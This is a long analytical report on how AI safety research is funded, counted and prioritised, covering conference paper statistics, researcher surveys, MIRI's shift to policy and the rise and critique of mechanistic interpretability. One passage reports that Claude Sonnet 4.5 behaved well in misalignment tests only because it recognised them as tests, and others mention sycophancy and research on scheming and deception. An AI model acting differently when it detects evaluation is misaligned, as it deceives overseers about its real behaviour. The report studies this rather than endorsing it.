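| Anthropic with its other evaluators | Less than METR's | Less than METR may publish |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed for each organisation | Their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

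These terms should make some new research possible. An evaluator with an employee's access can investigate whether a company's internal practice matches its public claims, which nobody can learn by testing a finished product. Because Anthropic has no veto, METR's staff can also start a project without worrying that the company will block it.

The companies still have some influence over the results. Even a narrow redaction can remove the one number that readers need, and a short delay could mean that a warning appears after the company has replaced the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its agreement may find it hard to refuse.

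An agreed scope may affect the agenda more than either of these, because it determines which questions the evaluators can investigate. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but those examiners can legally demand documents a bank would rather withhold, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it. Readers could judge the difference more easily if each report stated how many passages the company removed, how long it asked the evaluators to wait, and which questions the evaluators wanted to study but could not.

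## How much AI research goes to safety, and does that match what researchers say matters?

Most measurements of AI safety research count published papers, so they miss research that companies and their outside evaluators keep private. The most detailed recent count covers the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026, a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, so it excludes work on biased hiring software, for example.

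| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold, with most of the growth after 2023. The conferences accepted between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions throughout, so a general drop in standards doesn't explain the growth. Reviewers could still have become more willing to accept safety papers in particular, which would raise the share even if researchers submitted no more of them. ICLR also publishes the submissions it rejects, so someone could test this by running the same model on those.

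Some of the growth may come from new labels. A researcher who would once have called her paper a study of robustness may now call it a study of AI safety, and a model that reads only titles and abstracts could count it as an extra safety paper. The model can't have mislabelled more than about one in 300 ordinary papers from 2019, though, because it labelled only 9 of that year's 2,701 papers as safety papers.

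### What the papers are about and who writes them

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause mistakes) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) has 286. These four make up 73 per cent of the total. The smallest subfields include AI welfare with 2 papers, biological risk with 3, model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them) with 5, and AI control with 9.

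The small numbers partly reflect where people publish. Control and model organisms get a lot of attention from safety researchers, but many of them prefer to post their work online within days. A count of conference papers is therefore a better measure of how far safety has spread into mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could obtain had one (16 per cent). Papers without a known tie rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85 per cent of the growth. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the ties to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 or 18 per cent.

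Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside the community that grew up around effective altruism and the alignment forums. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder, but that is only about 5 per cent of the papers. Acknowledgements don't record indirect influence. A doctoral student may pick up a problem from a paper that Open Philanthropy funded without ever having contact with the foundation.

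Several events in 2023 may explain why the outsiders came, since authors must have done much of the work behind the 2024 papers that year. ChatGPT had just made language models famous, hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, and in July Meta released Llama 2, a fairly capable model that anyone could download. A university group could now study such a model's internals or try to break its safeguards without asking a company's permission. The mix of topics favours access to models as the explanation, since a small group can do interpretability and red-teaming with a downloaded model. If fear of catastrophe had been the main motive, one might expect more than 34 conference papers on scheming and deception, though researchers will have posted some of that work directly to the forums.

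### Why other counts give different answers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, searches a much larger collection of English-language articles. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety were released between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew 312 per cent over the period. These articles still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

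In a newer version of the data, which covers 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author. That is 21 per cent of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly a tenth of English-language AI research. That implies about two million English-language AI articles, of which nearly 3 per cent are about safety.

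ETO defines safety research broadly, as research that helps AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real conditions. This includes bias, explanation, and systems that coordinate well with people, which the conference count mostly puts in other categories. It usually excludes research agendas, most work on privacy and most work on public policy. ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles, wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right at least 74 per cent of the time. They then used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the result. ETO calls its figures estimates, which seems right.

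The broader definition gives the smaller share, 3 per cent against 8, mostly because the two figures cover different years. The conferences' 8.3 per cent comes from a year that ETO's data does not yet cover. Between 2019 and 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585, or 1.9 per cent, were about safety, so over the same years the broader definition gives the higher share.

Safety's share of AI research also varies by country. When Semafor reported ETO's first count, safety made up 2 per cent of AI research overall but 5 per cent of papers by Americans. From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles grew by 66 per cent in the United States, 365 per cent in China and 1,481 per cent in India. Most of the organisations that built the AI safety community are in the United States and Britain, so the faster growth elsewhere is another sign that people outside that community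 account for much of the increase, at least under a broad definition of safety.

Neither source is much use for comparing how companies divide their effort. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, points out that leading laboratories rarely publish work that would make frontier models more capable, but many still publish safety research. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the others. Half of its published research would be about safety, even though safety made up only a tenth of its work.

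### The case of RLHF

Safety research also gets harder to count when it succeeds commercially, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a way to give a system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. In their best-known demonstration, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

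The method has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each output a score r so that the scores predict the choices. The usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers A to B at 1/(1+e^(−(r_A−r_B))). If the scores are equal, the chance is one half, and if A's score is 2 higher it is about 88 per cent.
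3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original system to produce outputs with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

RLHF can teach a model to refuse to help with a poison or to write a more pleasing sales email, so it isn't specific to safety. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out later that year, and other developers soon made RLHF or similar methods a standard part of building products.

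Shared belief and commercial demand each explain part of this history. In 2017 there was no chatbot to sell, and several of the people involved were working on RLHF because they worried about alignment. Commercial demand largely explains why the rest of the industry adopted it five years later, since it made models that customers preferred. Some safety researchers now think the work did harm by speeding up commercial AI. Christiano defended it in a 2023 essay, arguing that people had to get the simplest method working before they could study how it fails. To judge between them, we would need to know how soon companies would have found something similar on their own. It probably wouldn't have taken them very long, since paying people to rate outputs is not an obscure idea, but even a year's delay might have mattered.

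The conference figures depend partly on how much work on RLHF and related methods counts as safety research. Alignment training is the second-largest subfield, and a paper in it may be about making models honest or about making ordinary preference training cheaper. Excluding the whole subfield would cut safety's share for 2019 to 2026 from 4.2 to 3.4 per cent. That would exclude too much, but a reader who considers RLHF ordinary product training would put the true figure between the two.

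### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Even a paper with a clear safety aim may measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the scores captured as much of the difference between models as possible. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on benchmarks meant to measure safety.

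In the paper "Safetywashing", scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, including benchmarks of truthfulness and moral knowledge and some popular tests of how well a model follows a user's wishes. But more capable models were not reliably less biased or less sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and they did worse on a test of whether a model lacks knowledge useful for making weapons. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. The paper recommends benchmarks on which a model can't improve just by becoming more capable.

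A high correlation between safety and capability scores weakens the case for paying safety researchers to raise the safety score, because developers will probably raise it anyway. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that tells fewer falsehoods is safer in some ways however it got there. The correlation could also arise because the companies that build the most capable models spend the most on safety training, rather than because capability itself improves safety scores. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by applying the safety method to a single model and checking whether its safety score rises while its capability score stays the same.

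Safety papers are hard to count because an abstract reporting a better score on a truthfulness benchmark reads like safety research whether or not the paper is. ETO's guidance partly addresses this by making a paper less likely to count if it presents benchmark gains as the main evidence of its value.

### What researchers say about priorities

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of the subset asked about AI safety research, 70 per cent said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it does now. The question defined safety research as work aimed primarily at reducing risks and not at improving capabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 47 per cent for a similar question in 2016, a figure Grace and colleagues later gave as 49,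 and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 per cent for one in 2019.

| Year of survey | Wanted safety prioritised more | Safety's share of conference papers that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47–49% | not counted |
| 2019 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 68% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 70% | 1.5% |

The surveys sampled different groups and didn't all define safety the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. But support for safety research had apparently reached about two thirds by 2019, five years before the big jump in papers. If researchers had simply been acting on this belief, the jump should have come sooner.

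The answers also don't show how much more safety research people want. Someone who wants safety to rise from 2 to 3 per cent of research gives the same answer as someone who wants it to rise to half. And respondents who want society to do more may not think that they, or their field, should start now. In the 2016 survey, 63 per cent thought the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it, was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. By 2023, 54 per cent called it very important or among the field's most important problems, and 57 per cent thought it was harder than most, but respondents still didn't generally rate it as more valuable to work on. These views are consistent, because a hard and important problem may be a poor use of researchers' time now if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

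Critics doubt that these surveys measure what AI researchers care about. AI Impacts, the project that runs them, has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected this funding had influenced the questions about extinction. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that at least one survey should cover existential risk, though not only that.

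In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 4,260 whose responses they analysed, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they take these results as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks.

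The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, as more than a third of Grace's respondents did, and still worry most about the misinformation they see every day. Misinformation was also near the top of Grace's list, and 86 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Both surveys had low response rates, and O'Donovan's was under 8 per cent.

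The open answers also don't show that safety gets too many papers. Economists are better placed than machine learning researchers to study job losses, so there is no reason to expect conference papers to match a list of worries item by item. Many of the papers on red-teaming and safeguards are about malicious use, which was the most common worry.

More recent surveys suggest growing unease. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to its 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic, while 39 per cent preferred faster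 progress. The surveys differ in wording and samples, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show that researchers want to work on safety, and some may favour one because they doubt that safety research will be ready in time.

### Which safety research experts would pay for

Funders who want more safety research still have to choose which areas to support. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked 53 specialists to rate the areas they knew. They rated each area's importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each area's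 "promise" score is the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
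| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The exact order means little, because three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. The broader pattern is more believable. Experts preferred testing and monitoring to theory, and they thought several kinds of computer security were important but too big for $10 million. People who chose which areas to rate may also have scored them too generously, which could help explain why 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

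These ratings differ considerably from the mix of conference papers. Dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, multi-agent safety, scheming and control together have 196 papers, about 8 per cent of the safety total, while interpretability alone has 28 per cent. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, interpretability was one of the directions interviewees were most excited about, along with governance research and tests that treat a model as a black box. Interpretability's popularity at the conferences therefore matched what some experts favoured at the time. Governance has only 26 conference papers, but few researchers would submit work on topics such as treaties to NeurIPS.

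Part of the mismatch would be expected even if researchers chose their topics well. The question about an extra $10 million favors areas where progress is still easy, which tend to be those where few people work. The paper counts also go back to 2019, when there was little reason to monitor AI agents. Other differences come from secrecy, since a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is valuable partly because it isn't published in conference proceedings.

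### Why the work lags behind the belief

One possible reason is that researchers misjudge each other. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers for their own opinions on disputed questions and for their guesses about what others in the field thought. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed in benchmarks and in scaling as a way to solve practical problems. They underestimated support for linguistic structure, building assumptions into models, and working with other disciplines.

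That is good evidence of misjudgement, the first requirement for pluralistic ignorance, at least among the few hundred who responded. It doesn't show that anyone chose a topic because of the misjudgement. It also concerns scaling and linguistics in 2022, and researchers might judge their colleagues' views on safety more accurately. Grace and colleagues report how much priority respondents thought safety should get, but not what respondents believed their colleagues thought. If most researchers had wrongly believed that few others wanted more safety research, the published figures of 68 and 70 per cent should have surprised them and led some to change topic. Papers did increase afterwards, but so much else happened in 2023 that the timing is very weak evidence that the figures caused the increase.

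The difficulty of changing topic helps explain which safety papers people write. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and interpretability use skills that many machine learning researchers already have. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised rational agents, relies less on those skills and has 27 papers. Newcomers to safety seem to have chosen topics close to their previous work, and some may not know the field well enough to see other options. In one survey of AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

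The difficulty of switching topics can't easily explain why the work grew so suddenly, because switching didn't become 25 times easier. An earlier lack of opportunity fits the timing better. In 2019, a researcher who agreed with Russell had few systems that could misbehave in the ways he described, and conference reviewers expect experiments. Language models provided such systems, and the number of papers rose even though the share of researchers wanting more safety work had barely changed for years.

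Opportunities to work on safety problems are still unevenly spread. In a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, five of the experts who supported testing for dangerous capabilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. Some of that testing also requires a company's unreleased model or information that governments keep secret. A university group convinced that engineered viruses are dangerous still has neither, so it may sensibly keep working on interpretability instead.

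## What has moved attention from one approach to alignment to another?

A university group that takes up mechanistic interpretability today is choosing an approach that barely existed before 2020. In 2014, someone who wanted to work on alignment would more likely have studied agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised rational agents. Researchers have since moved to experiments on large neural networks, including tests for dangerous or deceptive behaviour and attempts to read a network's internal computations. Many have explained why they moved, and some of their explanations can be checked against the dates of papers, grants and new models.

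### Two guesses about how powerful AI would be built

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work on agent foundations. MIRI (2024) says it began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Hardly anyone was paying for alignment work at the time, so a change of belief is the obvious explanation for the shift.

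MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, grouped the central problems under four headings:

- realistic world-models, or how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory, including how to choose when other agents can predict the choice;
- logical uncertainty, or what probability to give a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi, before working it out;
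- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can trust a more powerful agent whose reasoning it can't reproduce.

MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. It then favoured those that few others were working on and that could be studied mathematically.

Nate Soares, who led the institute for years, thought that seemingly small mistakes early in a system's design could make it extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice in the design of the C programming language in the early 1970s, which was to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programs still have security holes because of that choice. If Soares was right, people needed to understand reasoning and decision-making in general before they built a powerful system.

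Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that powerful AI might be "prosaic", meaning developers could build it from existing methods without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, which was enough for his argument. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and early AI was more likely to be prosaic.

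Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an early arrival at 20 per cent. With Christiano's factor of ten, the early case has a weight of 2 (0.2 × 10) and the late case 0.8, so about 70 per cent of the expected value of her work comes from the early case, even though she considers it unlikely. She should therefore study neural networks even if she doubts that they will lead to human-level AI.

Open Philanthropy was also sceptical of agent foundations before language models became impressive. In 2017 the head of its technical safety work gave about a 10 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help. He thought training systems on human reasoning and feedback looked more promising, and was struck by how few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach. He still wanted to fund some of it, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

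### What language models changed

The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest that many safety researchers came to hold a view similar to Christiano's. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven said people should focus on language models regardless of how likely that outcome was, because nobody can run experiments on a system from a future paradigm.

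Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, defended MIRI's earlier work, saying there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thought that the best work was all empirical, and that experiments had looked much less promising three or four years earlier. By this account, he moved to experiments because they had become more informative. Other researchers may have decided that the old theory was a mistake, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer them in these interviews.

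### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI gave up on some of its research well before it turned to policy. In 2017 it started a more engineering-heavy programme, separate from agent foundations, to find a new basis for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small corrections. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI stopped partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon general intelligence might arrive.

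MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their newer programme, but lack of money was not the problem. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had doubted the theory for years but kept funding MIRI.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders explained that they had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and politicians had also proved more willing to listen, which made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seem less unlikely. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarises the change as growing pessimism about alignment and relatively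 more hope for government action.

A researcher named Lisa disagreed in a note to MIRI's strategy update. She argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more people for empirical work. She expected technical evidence aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

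In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against it. Scott Garrabrant and others still planned to continue the research independently.

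A commenter on the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and their failure to find it did not mean physics was stuck. If the commenter is right, MIRI's lack of progress is evidence against one family of ideas, and it would be worth having a few more people with different assumptions work on the problem.

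MIRI's change of belief explains its own retreat from research well but does little to explain the growth of experiments elsewhere. Its leaders didn't join the experimenters. In 2020 they were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals too, and by December 2024 MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* illustrates this view. It credits people who study the insides of networks with important foundational work, but describes most AI engineering as building enormous networks without trying to understand minds.

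Most of the experimenters were new to the field. In the dataset of 323 events in AI safety, foundations and strategy account for 6 of the 9 events from 2005 to 2013, but only about 5 of the 82 non-financial events from 2024 to mid-2026. These counts partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler covered each period, but they are consistent with agent foundations staying small while many more people arrived to do other work. In 2016, Christiano argued for studying existing methods, but the largest increase in papers came after 2022, when newcomers had capable models to study. A new technical opportunity fits that delay better than the spread of his argument does.

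### The rise of mechanistic interpretability

In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, began publishing the "Circuits" papers about networks that classify images. They treated a network as a machine that people could take apart. A single neuron might respond to curves or to car windows, and a circuit is a group of connected neurons that performs a recognisable task. For example, a car detector could combine a neuron for windows with one for wheels, and respond when the windows are above the wheels. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

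The event dataset comes with yearly counts of papers on the preprint server arXiv whose titles or abstracts match certain search terms. The count for mechanistic interpretability in 2020 is about 34. The later figures are below, with those for RLHF.

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | RLHF and related methods | All AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
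| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

Each column comes from a separate search, so the first two are not strict subsets of the third. Still, interpretability's rise looks less unusual beside the growth of safety research as a whole. Its count grew 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, while the count for all safety papers grew almost 11-fold. Relative to all safety papers, interpretability fell from about 20 per cent in 2021 to 12 per cent in 2024, then recovered to 17 per cent in 2025. Whatever was drawing people into safety research in general is enough to explain interpretability's growth until 2024, but the jump in 2025 needs a separate explanation.

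New tools are one plausible reason attention has moved between approaches to alignment. By 2024 many researchers believed that individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts, and they hoped to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Ideally, each number stands for one concept. In May 2024 Anthropic found one that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers increased that number, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every response. In July Google DeepMind released a large set of ready-made autoencoders for its open models. Students could then start projects without paying to train their own autoencoders, and a project begun that autumn would often have become a paper in 2025.

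### Whose enthusiasm was it?

Dan Hendrycks's complaint about the influence of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers comes at the end of a longer technical argument. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, argue that the field's methods have repeatedly caused excitement and then disappointed. Their examples include:

- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values;
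- a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset in 2021 and the pattern disappeared;
- a 2023 analysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which took months to find the components behind one task. They performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They also think the goal may be impossible. A modern model takes up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. A summary that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks has helped develop that alternative, so he has a stake in the argument, but that doesn't affect the evidence about saliency maps.

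Defenders reply that the critics are giving up too soon. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems, and biologists have not given up. This is a fair point, but engineers design only the training process and the overall structure. Training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody chose them to be easy to read. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a mechanistic explanation makes it much easier to tell what is going on in a model, and that researchers have been finding simpler circuits that still describe the model faithfully.

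The remark about Anthropic is harder to assess because Hendrycks and Hiscott offer no evidence for it. Anthropic's leaders were enthusiastic about interpretability. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging more work on it in April 2025, the company had employed an interpretability team for about four years. But the essay can't have caused the growth up to 2024. The Circuits papers also came out before Anthropic existed, although Amodei was then a senior research leader at OpenAI, where Olah worked.

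By 2025 interest in mechanistic interpretability had spread well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, has three authors affiliated with Anthropic and others from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. Several of those organisations had received money from the grantmakers Hendrycks probably had in mind, but most researchers publishing safety papers at the big conferences had no known tie to a safety organisation or funder. Anthropic's leaders may have made the subject famous, and its published results gave others something to copy, but direct payment can explain only part of the surge in interest.

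Some researchers also believed that interpretability was necessary. Hubinger considered it the only way to rule out deception completely. Six of the interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* named interpretability as one of the most promising directions, more than named any other, though two spoke against it. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that interpretability appeals to AI researchers because they tend to be mathematically inclined and find a complete explanation attractive, whether or not they can get one.

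### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, described how they reached that decision. He recalled that the team had spent most of 2024 on the technique. At first they tried to improve measures of how well an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity in an interpretable form, and he doesn't think he learned much from this.

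Researchers then tried using the autoencoders for practical tasks. The autoencoders worked well when researchers didn't know what was happening inside a model and wanted ideas. When they already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods worked better, such as linear probes, which are basic classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise a concept in the model's activity. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

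Nanda was also impressed by a technique Anthropic had used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in tests for misalignment, but only because it recognised that they were tests. The researchers recorded the model's activity on two prompts, one saying that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from its activity during the evaluations, which seemed to stop it from recognising the tests. This helped a great deal with a real safety problem without anyone having to reverse-engineer the model.

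Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the team's new policy of picking problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well and checking progress on measurable tasks in today's models. When research starts from curiosity, Nanda aims to look for such a task within about two weeks. The team still studies models' internals, but also does work that has little to do with mechanisms.

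This is one of the clearest cases of researchers changing topic because they changed their minds, since the team kept the same employer and could still use all its old tools. Neel Nanda had been growing more pessimistic about the ambitious version of the field since mid-2024, months before the announcement, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme. Google may have preferred research with a clearer use, but Nanda bases his own explanation on experimental results that other people can repeat. He also says that more capable models now let his team study behaviour it couldn't have studied a year earlier, so a new opportunity made the old work easier to leave.

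Critics had questioned the purpose of interpretability long before this. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from within the safety community, describes how its author gave a presentation on the subject and struggled to answer a listener who didn't see the point. The essay seems to have discouraged few people. Disappointing results from a leading team that had spent a year trying to make the technique work may be more persuasive. Nanda has also supervised about 50 MATS scholars, so many younger researchers will have heard his reasons directly. They may not all agree with him, and the number of papers more than doubled in the year of the announcement.

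### Are neurons readable after all?

The Circuits papers treated the individual neuron as a sensible unit to study. Later work on language models persuaded most of the field otherwise, and Sharkey and colleagues expressed the standard view in 2025 when they wrote that networks don't divide naturally into their architectural components. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders mainly to find better units than neurons.

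In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. For example, a neuron that activates positively for legal language and negatively for cooking would seem to mix unrelated concepts if both directions were counted together. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

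If these findings hold for other models, sparse autoencoders were partly a solution to a problem that is less common in neurons than researchers thought. As in Kitcher's model, a shared belief that single neurons were unpromising to study may have led few people to check them.

Nanda's objection would still apply even if neurons were readable, because knowing what a neuron does is useful for safety only if it helps someone do a job better than a linear probe would. If Cammarata is right, people who left ambitious interpretability because they thought it was impossible have much more reason to reconsider than those who left because simpler methods worked better.

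### Tests and staged deception

Work on evaluations grew for different reasons. Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, the group that became METR, in 2022, and Apollo Research followed in 2023, before the British and American governments set up their institutes in November 2023. The event dataset lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, most of it from governments. The groups did have earlier funding, but general grants to them or their parent organisations wouldn't appear in that category. Still, the founders evidently saw a need for testing before most of the public money arrived.

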